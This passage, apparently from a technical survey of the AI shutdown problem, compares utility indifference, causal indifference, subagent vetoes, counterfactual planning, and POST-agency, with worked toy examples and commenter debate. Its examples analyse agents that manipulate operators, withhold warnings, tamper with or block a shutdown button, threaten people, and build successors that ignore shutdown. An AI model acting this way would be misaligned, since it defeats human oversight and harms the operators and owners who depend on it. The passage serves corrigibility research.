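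A commenter then worked out one that is. Let p again be the chance of a press. Shutting down at once scores 10p. Making paperclips until a press appears scores 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p. The two are equal when p = 5/9, and every other plan then scores less. The agent therefore keeps making paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. It calculates that it earns 50/9, about 5.6. It actually earns 2 when it makes paperclips and nothing when it shuts down at once, an average of 10/9.

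An agent that made seven paperclips and stopped would actually earn 7, without touching the button or provoking anybody. The objective doesn't count the benefit of this restraint, which is that people don't press the button, because that benefit comes through the protected variable. An agent that ignores its influence on the button also ignores harmless influence, such as behaving well enough that nobody wants to switch it off.

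### Fixing the odds in advance

Armstrong's recipe in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* takes the odds of the protected variable's values in the edited model from a second distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise. This distribution is a baseline, or default way of acting. The recipe conditions on the button, but designers can use the same baseline with an intervention instead.

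In the four-action game, the agent then makes 10 paperclips if the baseline probability of a press is below one half, and shuts down at once if it is above one half. In the ten-step game, the threshold is 5/9. Below it, the agent makes eight paperclips, sees people press the button and shuts down for the last two steps. Designers can predict this behaviour without solving for an equilibrium, and the agent does not need to randomise.

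Intervening does not fix the recipe's other weakness, which is that unrealistic odds can leave the agent with no reason to watch the button. A commenter suggested letting the agent take its past actions as they happened and treat only its current choice as random. It would then start watching the button as soon as it had done something that might provoke people. Taylor answered that the odds of a press depend on all of the agent's future behaviour, so designers would have to assume a policy for the rest of the game too. She also suspected that such an agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself to make its current odds permanent.

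Another suggestion in that thread was to choose a baseline that predicts fairly well how the agent behaves when given that baseline. This would keep the probabilities realistic, but it brings back the fixed point. In the four-action game, a baseline with a low chance of a press leads the agent to make paperclips, which makes a press certain. A baseline with a high chance leads it to shut down, which rules out a press. The only accurate baseline is a probability of exactly one half, and it is accurate only if the agent breaks the tie by tossing a fair coin.

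A constant q requires neither the equilibrium nor the assumed policy. It is not meant to be accurate, so designers can choose it purely for how much readiness they want. This is probably the best choice for a shutdown button, where too much preparation reduces output somewhat and too little could leave machinery running. It is less convincing for a variable such as a user's preferences, which has many possible values and no obvious set of weights.

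### No reason to inform people

Carey and Everitt assess causal indifference against a standard they call shutdown instructability. An agent meets this standard if it always shuts down when an intervention sets a shutdown request, if the user stays vigilant enough to make the request when it is needed, and if shutting down leaves the user no worse off on average than a neutral outcome would. In their version of causal indifference, the two futures have equal weight, and v is −k if the agent or any of its subagents keeps running after a request, and 0 otherwise.

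They prove that the agent meets the standard for a suitable k, assuming that some obedient policy exists and that, for all sufficiently large k, the policies the method selects keep the user vigilant and make shutdown harmless. In the proof, if a policy leaves any chance that the agent keeps running after a shutdown request, a large enough k makes the expected penalty exceed any possible gain in u, so the agent chooses a policy that obeys.

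Causal indifference relaxes two of the conditions that utility indifference needs. It requires only one available first action that leaves the agent able to obey a later request, because the agent will seek out that action. Requests can also have zero probability, because the agent plans for a request set by intervention, however unlikely a real one is.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about vigilance, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which it fails. A human operator prefers shutdown with probability one half. If the agent leaves the operator alone, the operator requests shutdown exactly when they prefer it. If the agent manipulates the operator, they may fail to request it. Agents with utility indifference and agents with causal indifference both manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they receive. When the operator wrongly lets the agent continue,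 the operator's utility is −4. The operator's average utility over all cases is −1/4, which is no better than shutting down.

A causally indifferent agent chooses manipulation here because it raises the agent's reward even with the instruction held fixed. A chatbot might flatter its users because flattered users write longer messages. The flattery can also prevent a request to stop, by making users less likely to notice that they should stop, but the agent attaches no value to that effect, good or bad.

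The intervention that removes the agent's reason to deceive the user about shutdown also removes its reason to warn the user about faults in its plan. Suppose the agent knows of such a fault, and telling the user would lower its output under u from 10 to 9.99. The warning could help only by leading the user to request shutdown, but in the edited model it can't affect whether the user does so. With q at one half and a clean shutdown worth 0, the agent scores 4.995 if it gives the warning and 5 if it says nothing, so it says nothing.

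Carey and Everitt conclude that causal indifference improves on utility indifference because it prepares the agent for instructions and discourages it from building subagents that ignore them. However, it does not make the agent inform the human properly, and none of the earlier methods they examine fully meets their standard. Their own algorithm imposes the three conditions directly as constraints. Its drawback is that vigilance and harmlessness are defined by what is truly good for the user, and a designer who could specify that would have little need for a shutdown button. They suggest approximating vigilance by training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and using an indifference method to discourage it from lying.

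### Is the switching problem already solved?

According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, posted in late 2025, designing an agent that lets people switch its utility function is an unsolved problem. In a comment that drew no replies, one reader disagreed, claiming that utility indifference with "a known tweak" fully solves the narrow problem of letting people switch the function at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the switch.

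In one example, a man called Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If a radio signal redirects him to St Paul's Cathedral, his pay is adjusted so that he loses nothing by the change. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when the signal comes, he receives an extra £10.

The tweak is to calculate the adjustment when the signal arrives, based on where Bob is and what the traffic is like then. A commenter called Karl had proposed the same thing under So8res's announcement in October 2014. After a press, Karl's agent receives v, plus the best value of u it could still have obtained, minus the best value of v it can still obtain. This late compensation defeats the lottery device, but not Taylor's sleeping agent, which does not know what its successor has drawn. Karl's comment also allows for an actuary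 who calculates the compensation afterwards with full knowledge of events, which would handle that case too.

The claim therefore seems right on the narrow question. The essay's complaint about its last attempted fix, that the agent terrifies its user after every setback, does not apply to an agent whose compensation already reflects the setback. But the essay's criteria also require the agent to preserve the code that performs the switch and to build the same button into any AI it creates. Bob has no reason to do the equivalent. As the reader points out, he would not give up one second to take a route that passes close to both buildings, so he would not stop to repair a broken radio either.

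Karl's proposal is the limiting case of lackofcheese's 2014 proposal as the fixed probability of shutdown goes to zero. With a higher probability, Bob would begin to prepare for a change of destination. He would take a detour that adds one minute to the trip to the bridge but would save ten on the way to the cathedral whenever that probability is above 1/11. He would still leave the radio broken, because he plans for the change with the same fixed probability whether or not a signal can reach him.

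## Planners that reason inside an edited world model

Causal indifference combines two imagined futures into one score, so the designers have to choose how much weight each future gets. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell instead assign each future to a separate subagent and let the subagents negotiate.

### Two subagents with vetoes

In the same toy problem, a work subagent maximises E[u | do(unpressed)] and a shutdown subagent maximises E[v | do(pressed)]. The agent takes an action only if both subagents accept it. Otherwise it takes a default action that the designers chose beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents reason extremely well, that they can sign binding contracts with each other, and that the default is not already the best outcome for either.

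They expect the subagents to bet all their influence on the button by agreeing that the agent's last action will serve u if the button is up and v if it is down. The work subagent plans as though the button will certainly stay up, so it thinks it is giving away control only in a case that will never arise. The shutdown subagent plans as though the button will certainly be down, so it also thinks it is giving away nothing. Once both agree, the real state of the button determines which of them controls the agent.

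They also expect the vetoes to keep the agent's options open, because the first action has to do at least as well as the default under both utility functions. Suppose the default in the construction project is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to both subagents. The shutdown subagent vetoes building machines without halting code, but neither subagent loses by building machines that have it. Causal indifference also favours the halting code, but it lets a large enough gain in u outweigh any loss in v, whereas no gain in u can outweigh a veto.

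Wentworth and Lorell's last claim is that the agent will leave the button alone, because its actions don't affect the button in either edited model. They are least confident of this claim, because bets with outsiders who model the button correctly might give the agent a reason to interfere.

The vetoes set a minimum for each subagent, and bargaining decides how they divide anything above it. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the work subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues u. One commenter doubted that designers could arrange this, because a subagent with an absolute veto can refuse everything until it gets an equal share. If the subagents reach an efficient compromise, the whole agent should act much as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the two expectations. Bargaining power then has the same role as q in causal indifference.

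For a button that people can press at any time, the proposal uses one subagent for each step at which the first press could come, and one more for the case in which it never comes:

- The subagent for "never" maximises E[u | do(unpressed at every step)].
- The subagent for step T maximises E[v | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T)].

Two subagents would not be enough. They could agree to fix the agent's goal permanently based on the button's state after the first step, and the agent could then ignore a later press. The subagent for a press at step 5 would veto that contract.

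Wentworth and Lorell suggest the same approach for other ways of instructing an agent, with one subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. A commenter objected that the number of subagents grows exponentially, and that even a small chance of a veto from each makes a veto almost certain. If each of 500 subagents independently has a 1 percent chance of vetoing, the chance of at least one veto is more than 99 percent. Another commenter replied that the vetoes would not be independent in the shutdown case. Dividing time into finer steps adds subagents, but neighbouring ones want nearly the same thing. That reply doesn't apply to unrelated instructions, such as building a power plant and baking a cake.

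### The lottery objection

One commenter argued that the two subagents would still agree to manipulate the button. In the commenter's example, somebody has entered the agent in a lottery, and winning would bring many paperclips and make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter reduced this to three equally likely scenarios. In the first, people press the button, and in the second, they don't. Both utilities are 0 in these two scenarios. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, u is 6 and v is −6. The agent can decide in advance what to do with the button if it gains control.

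| Plan if the agent gains control | E[u given unpressed] | E[v given pressed] | E[u under do(unpressed)] | E[v under do(pressed)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the agent plans to press the button, the button stays unpressed only in the ordinary scenario, where u is 0. The pressed scenarios have v of 0 and −6, which average −3. If the agent plans to leave the button up, the control scenario joins the unpressed group. The unpressed scenarios then average 3 under u, and the only pressed scenario has a v of 0. Both conditional expectations rise by 3, so both subagents would accept a plan that fixes the state of the button.

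Under an intervention, something outside the agent sets the button in all three scenarios, so each subagent averages over all three whatever the plan is. The averages are 6/3 = 2 and −6/3 = −2 in both rows, so neither subagent gains by choosing one plan over the other. The commenter agreed that the objection had assumed ordinary conditioning, and then could not see a flaw in the causal version.

### What the vetoes leave unprotected

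Wentworth and Lorell regard the choice of default action as the most important new problem their design creates. Doing nothing is the obvious safe default, but if v rewards it above everything else, the shutdown subagent can maximise v by vetoing every proposal. A less extreme v can still keep the agent from acting. Suppose that halting code fails once in a million shutdowns, which gives the machines an expected value of −1 under v. The default has a higher value, so the shutdown subagent vetoes the machines however useful they are.

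A commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent one extra unit of v. If the contract has the agent take this action after a press, the shutdown subagent gains from signing and can accept a first action that lowers v by up to one unit. The machines would then barely pass. The size of the bonus determines how much risk the agent may pose to shutdown, so designers would have to set it about as carefully as q.

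Another objection concerned long-term investment. An investment might cost 1 unit now and return 10 in every later step. The people in charge would want the agent to make it if an early shutdown was unlikely, but a subagent certain of a press at the next step would see only the cost and veto it. The reply was that the cost and the return are both measured in u, while the shutdown subagent maximises v. This seems right if v rewards only a clean shutdown, because the shutdown subagent then objects only to investments that make shutting down harder. If v also counts output before the press, the objection stands.

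The design does nothing to protect the people who operate the button. If a useful plan kills them as a side effect, both subagents still expect the button to take its assigned state. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this but say they set out to solve only the toy problem. They hope a working shutdown mechanism would protect designers from mistakes while they experiment with simpler goals, although v itself would have to be right from the start. But the mechanism would not protect against a plan that kills the operators before they can use it.

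The vetoes do protect the connection between the button and the agent. A commenter had suspected that the subagents would tamper with the signal that reports the button's state, since their models treat only the button itself as certain. But the shutdown subagent expects the button to be down and needs the agent to know, so it would veto a wire that always reports "unpressed". The work subagent would veto one that always reports "pressed", which leaves an accurate wire as the only one acceptable to both.

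### Learning in one world and planning in another

The subagents may not be essential. A commenter proposed a single planner that accepts only actions at least as good as the default under both expectations. Another reader raised the more practical problem of how to build a capable learner that does not correct the false assumption about its button. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) addresses this problem with an agent design that has a single planner and two separate descriptions of the world.

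The learning world diagram describes the real system. The agent acts, the world changes, and the agent adds what it observes to a record. A learning system uses the record to predict how the world responds to actions, and designers judge it only by the accuracy of those predictions. The planning world diagram describes an imagined future that starts from the present state and follows the learned predictions, except where the designers have changed the diagram. The agent works out the best policy for the planning world and takes the resulting action in the real world. It repeats this at every step with a new planning world.

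Holtman's main worked example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. Its owners might first reward it for every smiling person, then discover a loophole and exclude people who smile because of drugs. The two diagrams treat the parts of the system as follows.

| Part | Learning world | Planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal signal | Whatever people or the agent last entered | The present signal stands in for all later ones |
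| Rest of the environment | Responds to actions as it really does | Responds as the learning system predicts |
| Record of observations | Grows at every step | Absent |
| Reward | Absent | The reward function in the present signal, applied at every step |
| Action | Copied from the best policy in the planning world | Chosen to maximise total reward |

Suppose the current function rewards each new paperclip. The agent can use the step to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10,000 whatever happens.

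| First action | Reward in step 1 | Step 2, scored by the latest signal | Step 2, scored by the present signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0 | 10^10,000 | at most 10 |

An agent that plans with an accurate diagram uses the latest signal and takes over the terminal. It would fight people for access even with only a 1 percent chance of winning. Holtman edits the diagram so that the arrows leaving the later signals start from the present signal instead. The agent would then lose 10 paperclips and gain nothing by entering the new function. It still obeys real updates, because the next planning world begins with whatever signal people have entered by then.

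The stop button works in a similar way. In the learning world, pressing it switches the agent into a mode in which it does nothing, but the planning world has no such mode. The learning system can correctly predict that people will press the button, while the planner works out what it would do next if the press had no effect on it. Holtman removes the arrow from the button to the agent and leaves the arrows into the button in place, whereas do(unpressed) sets the button itself to unpressed.

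Holtman argues that only the planner in the planning world maximises reward, and in that world the button does not stand in its way. The real agent carries out a policy and does not separately pursue reward. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that an intelligent enough agent would notice the button standing between it and its reward and remove it, because this objection confuses the two worlds.

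The agent can still gain from blocking the button for other reasons. It might plan to threaten people with death unless they help make paperclips. If it predicts that people will give in more readily when they cannot reach the button, it will block the button before threatening them. Holtman's agent also has a safeguard that stops it when its expected utility passes a limit, and a sufficiently promising plan of coercion would trigger this before the agent acted. A plan that stayed below the limit would go ahead unless people reached the button first.

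The agent may also dismantle the terminal for its metal, like the robotic arm in the earlier example. Designers can reduce this risk by putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent scrap that is nearby and easier to get. In earlier simulations that Holtman cites, people in the planning world end up physically attacking the agent because their terminal does not work. An agent that foresees such an attack may prepare for it in the real world, even though people there have a working terminal and would not need to attack.

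Holtman concedes that the design does not solve the problem of subagents. An agent that builds a subagent does so to increase its reward in the planning world, where copying the stop button into the subagent has no benefit.

### Does the agent prefer successors that ignore the button?

Holtman's 2019 paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had claimed more. It describes an agent meant to satisfy all the requirements of Soares and colleagues, including the one about successors. The agent runs a factory that makes 10 cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can give up one car in any step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay. The correction pays the agent once, at the moment of the press:

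compensation = (value of carrying on under u) − (value of switching to v).

The simulated agent then stops lobbying. It also plans as though the button press will never matter. If it has the chance in step 6, it stops production to install a line that would make 20 petrol cars per step, even though it can predict that people will press the button before the line makes any cars.

This compensation protects the agent's own shutdown instructions better than Soares and colleagues' version did. It subtracts what an agent with an intact v would earn after the press. If the real agent has let its copy of v become corrupted, it earns less than that amount, and the compensation doesn't cover the difference. The agent therefore has a reason to keep v intact, as long as a press has some chance of happening. But a machine in the outside world that cannot stop lowers both amounts equally, so that damage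 still cancels out.

To deal with such machines, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a penalty to u. The agent loses 10,000 in every step in which an agent that switched to v could not expect a total of at least 5. Contrary to what one reader thought, this doesn't give the agent a new reason to press its own button, because the compensation also includes the penalty, and pressing the button does not avoid it.

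The paper tests the penalty with a second assembly line for petrol cars. The agent can build a line that stops when it sends a signal, or an equally expensive line that never stops. Without the penalty the agent is indifferent between them, and with the penalty it builds the one that can stop.

When a reader cited this result in response to the two-subagent proposal, one of the two people who wrote the proposal replied that the 2019 agent would build successors that resist shutdown. He argued that until the button is pressed, the agent acts like a permanent maximiser of u, which would prefer a successor that keeps pursuing u after the press. The reader pointed to the simulation and asked for a counterexample. In the example he gave, the agent makes a single choice between two machines that each make one petrol car per step. One continues forever, and the other switches to electric cars when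 people press the button. He predicted that the agent without the penalty would prefer the machine that ignores the button, but was less sure about the agent with the penalty.

The paper's formulas confirm the critic's prediction that, without the penalty, the agent prefers the machine that ignores the button. The paper's simulations use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 in every step forever is worth 10. The two machines earn the same until the press. The compensation at that point is based on what would follow if the agent carried on pursuing u even though people had pressed the button. In that imagined future, the machine that ignores the button goes on making petrol cars worth 2 each, for a total of 20, while the other machine makes electric cars worth 1 each, for a total of 10.

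The simulation gave a different answer because its stoppable line waits for a signal from the agent and does not monitor the button. In the imagined future where the agent carries on with u, it never sends the signal, so both lines keep making petrol cars and the agent is indifferent between them. The paper is therefore right about its own example, but the example leaves out the kind of successor the critic had in mind.

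With the penalty, the agent chooses the obedient machine in the critic's example too. Under v, the machine that ignores the button has a value of −20 after the press, below the required 5, while the obedient one has a value of 10. But the penalty depends only on the total value. If the agent also had a factory that could make 10 electric cars per step, the total under v with the disobedient machine would be 100 − 20 = 80, so no penalty would apply and the agent would again prefer that machine. The penalty also misses a machine that makes only petrol engines, because v counts finished cars. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* acknowledges the engine example and expects that advanced agents will usually want to be able to stop and redirect their subagents. This is plausible for an agent that is unsure what it will need later, but it is not part of the proof.

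Wentworth and Lorell's subagents would handle the critic's two machines without a penalty. The work subagent keeps the button up in its model, where both machines make petrol cars forever, so it has no reason to prefer the disobedient one. The shutdown subagent keeps the button down in its model, expects −20 from the disobedient machine, and vetoes it if the default is worth more than −20.

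## Bets the agent will lose

Wentworth and Lorell worried that outsiders with accurate beliefs about the button might make bets with their agent. Any planner that uses an edited model is vulnerable to such bets. Cutting the button off from its causes in the model removes the agent's influence over it, but also the influence of the people who push it.

### A ticket that never pays

Suppose people push the button with 50 percent probability, and it goes down if and only if someone pushes it. Under do(unpressed), people still push it half the time, because the intervention doesn't change their behaviour, but the button stays up. The planner therefore acts as if pushing had no effect on the button's state.

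An outsider now offers the planner a ticket that pays 1 if someone pushes the button and the button stays up. This never happens with a working button, but it happens half the time in the edited model, so the planner will pay up to 0.5 for the ticket. The table compares this ticket with three others and shows what a planner would pay if it conditioned on the button being unpressed.

| Ticket pays 1 if | Real value | Value given unpressed | Value under do(unpressed) |
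|---|---|---|---|
| someone pushes and the button stays up | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| someone pushes and the button goes down | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| nobody pushes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the button stays up | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The conditioning planner infers from an unpressed button that nobody pushed it, so it refuses the first ticket but overpays for the third. The intervening planner correctly values bets on people's behaviour and misjudges only bets that involve the button.

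Under causal indifference, the agent also considers a future in which the button is held down, where the first ticket pays nothing. If v rewards only a clean shutdown, the agent does not care about money in that future and will still pay up to 0.5 for the ticket. If u and v both count the money, it will pay at most q × 0.5, which is 0.25 when q is one half.

A planner that pays 0.9 for the last ticket loses 0.4 on average, but it gains 0.1 whenever nobody pushes the button. If it pays 0.4 for the first ticket, it loses the full 0.4 whenever the button works. Even this bet is not a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens), because the ticket would pay out if the button jammed. A Dutch book would also lose money in the edited model, so a planner that places all its bets before looking at the button would refuse it. The planner's probabilities are consistent with one another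 but wrong about the button, and an outsider has to know how the button works to profit from them.

### Staking everything on a broken wire

Fallenstein had earlier described a more extreme bet against Armstrong's version of utility indifference, in which the agent plans as if the signal from its button will fail. Suppose the signal actually fails once in 10^100 presses. The agent finds a businessperson who owns ten times as much as it does, promises to have its own button pressed, and proposes a bet. The agent will hand over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson will do the same if it fails. The businessperson sees an almost certain profit. The agent expects to end up with 11 times its present wealth, but it almost certainly loses everything.

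This bet also gives the agent a reason to press the button. If its present wealth is worth 1 and people press the button half the time, it values the bet at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6. If it ensures that the button is pressed, it values the bet at 11. Causal indifference avoids this particular problem.

Taylor's "bad bets" objection applies to causal indifference itself. Because the agent gains utility only when the hidden die decides the button's state, it will accept any bet that would make sense if people's pushes and the button were unrelated. Taylor attributed the problem to the agent ignoring almost all of the real probability. He hoped for a form of utility indifference that needed no causal counterfactual, but was unsure whether one existed.

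### A proof that some bad bets are unavoidable

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) shows that two attractive conditions conflict for an agent that has a utility function U and should be indifferent to some event, such as a button press.

- **Sane pure bets:** if actions A and B make the event equally likely, and E[U | A] is greater than E[U | B], the agent prefers A.
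- **Weak indifference:** if A has higher expected utility than B given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers A, however the two actions affect the event's probability.

Weak indifference is meant to express that the agent will not pay to influence the event. In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who urges the king he visits to surrender, so that king's country has a 10 percent chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

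| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The two conditions lead the agent in a circle:

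1. If the courier visits Northland, sane pure bets favours betting on Southland, for 0.8 instead of 0.1.
2. Weak indifference favours placing that same bet by way of Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins.
3. With the courier now visiting Southland, sane pure bets favours betting on Northland.
4. Weak indifference favours placing that bet by way of Northland, which saves the fee again and returns the agent to the first row of the table.

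No agent can satisfy both conditions without circular preferences. Audere notes that the same kind of case exists for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

One commenter translated the story into shutdown terms. A Northland victory stands for no shutdown, and visiting Northland stands for looking dangerous, which makes people likely to press the button. Betting on Northland means building factories that are useful only if the agent keeps running, while betting on Southland means doing work that people can interrupt with little loss. An agent that looks dangerous should choose the interruptible work. But if a causally indifferent agent applies U in both futures with q at one half, the four actions score 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. It avoids the fee and makes the bet that will probably lose, so its real expected utility is 0.1 instead of the 0.8 it could have had.

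### Which condition to give up

Weak indifference is meant to stop an agent from paying to have its button pressed, but it relies on conditional expectations, which the agent can raise by rigging the button. Suppose an agent will earn 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with equal probability, and can choose which earnings trigger a press. If earnings of 1 or 2 trigger it, the agent averages 1.5 given a press and 3.5 given no press. If earnings of 3 also trigger it, the averages rise to 2 and 4. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer the second arrangement even if it must pay 0.4 for it, and that arrangement raises the chance of a press from 50 to 75 percent.

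Restating the condition with interventions removes this fault but not the contradiction. In the war story, U depends only on the action and the winner, so setting the winner from outside gives the same expected utilities as observing who wins. Weakening the condition does not help much either. Audere considers an agent that is merely indifferent between actions with the same expected utility in each state of the event. This weaker condition, combined with sane pure bets and consistent preferences, implies weak indifference. The argument uses a third action, with A's expected utilities and B's probability of the event, to compare A and B. One commenter asked how to construct such an action, and an agent with few options may not have one.

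Another commenter suggested tossing a coin between the two actions worth 0.8, which favours neither country. That is a good policy when all four actions are available, but the agent's preferences become circular again if it can choose only between two of them at a time. If the agent acted on those preferences, someone could lead it through a series of swaps back to where it started, charging it a little for each one.

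A defender of edited models must therefore reject sane pure bets. The commenter who translated the war story argued that this condition was never desirable. An AI might raise human intelligence through careful studies, or more quickly with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the button is almost certain not to be pressed either way, sane pure bets favours the virus, which is a good reason not to treat the condition as a test of safety. However, causal indifference, the commenter's proposed remedy, also favours the virus if the virus produces more u with the button held up, unless v counts heavily enough against it.

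### False beliefs or unusual preferences

An agent can make losing bets even when its beliefs are accurate. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* compares an agent convinced that a coin will never land heads with one that believes the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. The paper calls this "effective disbelief" and proves that the two agents behave the same way for any event whose probability they cannot influence.

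Let p be the probability of the event, and let G be the average reward, counting futures in which the event happens as zero. An agent that disbelieves in the event maximises G / (1 − p), because it spreads all its probability over the other futures. An agent that gets a fixed reward c if the event happens maximises G + cp. If p is the same for every policy, both agents rank policies by G alone. If the agents can change p, their rankings can differ, and a high enough c gives the second agent a reason to make the event happen. An agent can affect whether people press the button, which is why Taylor needed the die.

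Taylor's agent can therefore know that its ticket is almost certainly worthless and still buy it, because it cares only about the rare cases in which the die determines the outcome. This answers the worry that an intelligent agent would eventually discover and correct its mistake about the button, but the agent's owners still lose the money.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, also relies on preferences. He proposes training agents that have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

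| Choice | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

Thornley's agent allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip whether its life is short or long. The reasoning is like that of a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because he thinks the money is wasted whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. Thornley replies that the driver would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the money and lose it, while his agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life.

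Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticizes this kind of agent. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. In his example, an agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button to give itself more time. An agent without preferences over the length of its life presses the button only some of the time, however many coins the extra time would bring, so there is no upper limit on the coins it can miss. Thornley is right that the agent makes no mistake by its own standards, but its owners can still suffer the loss Thorstad describes.

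Thornley expects competent agents to give every length of life some probability, because an agent that gave one length zero probability might accept a bet in which it loses everything if it lives that long and gains nothing otherwise. But his agent still ignores how likely each length is when it chooses, so it can accept poor odds on the date of its own shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

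Hudson's alternative lets the agent refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. It then rewards each action by the value the agent predicts if it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent has no reason to try to prevent updates, and the bonus leads it to accept them. Hudson proves that this doesn't reduce performance before the first update request. The agent really could refuse, so the prediction requires no false belief. But the method can lead the agent to buy a losing bet, such as a ticket that pays 1 if a shutdown request arrives and the agent keeps running. If a request has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the agent will pay up to 0.5 for the ticket, because it values the ticket as if it will refuse the request. When the request arrives, the agent accepts it and loses the bet. Hudson's guarantee doesn't cover this loss because it comes after the request.

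### How much the losses matter

A reader of the two-subagent proposal pointed out that others could take money from the agent. The reply was that people should expect some inefficiency from an agent that accepts correction. Another commenter thought this abandoned part of the problem, which was to build such an agent without losing capability, including through bad bets.

Whether the losses are acceptable depends on their size. Audere gives an example in which the losses of the agent in *Corrigibility* have no limit. A sealed container holds a bet on whether anyone will press the button, and nobody will open it until long after the time for pressing has passed, so the bet cannot affect whether anyone presses. The agent will still accept terms that create one paperclip if nobody presses and destroy a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. Audere suggests looking for designs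 that make bad bets only within known limits.

Causal indifference can provide such a limit for bets on the button's state if v counts money in the same way as u. Suppose a bet gains g if the button stays up and loses L if it goes down. The agent accepts only if q × g is greater than (1 − q) × L. If q is 0.5, it never risks more than it stands to gain, but if q is 0.99, it will risk up to 99 times as much. The disadvantage is that after a press, the agent then has goals besides shutting down. In a discussion of Audere's proof, one commenter objected to this because they didn't want an agent with a shutdown button to plan for doing well after someone presses it.

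Designers could also forbid the agent to bet on whether its button is pressed. That would stop the sale of tickets, but building a factory that pays off only if the agent keeps running is also a bet on the button. An agent that overestimates its chance of continuing to run will build too many such factories.

### Bets that make a press worth causing

A bet can lose the agent money, but the greater danger is that it can give the agent a new reason to influence the people who push the button. In the earlier example, the agent earns 10 by working normally and 9 by alarming people, which raises the chance of a push from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose it also holds ten tickets that each pay 1 if someone pushes and the button stays up. With the button held up, normal work is now worth 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15, and alarming people is worth 9 + 10 × 0.9 = 18. Even three tickets would be enough to make alarming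 people worth more. If v rewards only a clean shutdown, the future with the button held down doesn't change this ranking. The agent therefore alarms people, and when they push the button, it goes down and the tickets pay nothing.

The outsider who sold the tickets doesn't have to want this to happen, because selling worthless tickets is profitable anyway. Wentworth and Lorell were therefore right to worry about outside bets. The intervention removes any gain that comes through the button's state, but the tickets reward the push itself. If the designers held the push fixed instead, an outsider could sell tickets that pay if someone decides to push but doesn't.

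The reply about inefficiency also suggested patching the two-subagent design with a third subagent, which would use the unedited model and care only about making money by betting against the other two. This should bring the whole agent's odds into line with reality, but the proposer did not know whether it would lead the agent to influence the button.

If the trader could pay the other subagents to act, it could profit by getting the agent to alarm people. The work subagent is certain that the button will stay up, so it will sell tickets that pay 1 if the button is pressed for almost nothing. Suppose the trader buys 100 of them at 0.05 each. They are worth 50 on average if the agent works normally and 90 if it alarms people, so the trader gains 40 from the alarm. The work subagent thinks that alarming people costs 1 and has no effect on the button, so it will agree for a payment of 2. The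 shutdown subagent expects the button to be down whatever the agent does, and has no reason to object if v rewards only a clean shutdown.

Hudson addresses a related problem, where a predictor rewarded for accuracy steers the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. He has two predictors compete, so that one gains exactly what the other loses and neither benefits from changing the action. This would not be enough here, because two traders could both profit at the work subagent's expense, and both would then want a press.

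Designers could instead forbid the trader to pay for actions and use it only to set odds. If the other subagents plan with those odds, they learn that jamming the button makes a press less likely, and the original manipulation incentive returns. If they ignore the odds, they keep accepting bad bets. As a compromise, designers could let the accurate model veto contracts with outsiders and leave all other decisions to the edited models. That would block the tickets but not the unwise factories. Audere's proof shows that no patch can both make every pure bet sane and preserve weak indifference, unless the agent's preferences are circular.

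## Inconsistencies inside the edited world and over time

An edited model can mislead the agent even when nobody offers it a bet. In a model where the button stays up, the agent has to predict what people will do when they push it and nothing happens.

### When the button fails

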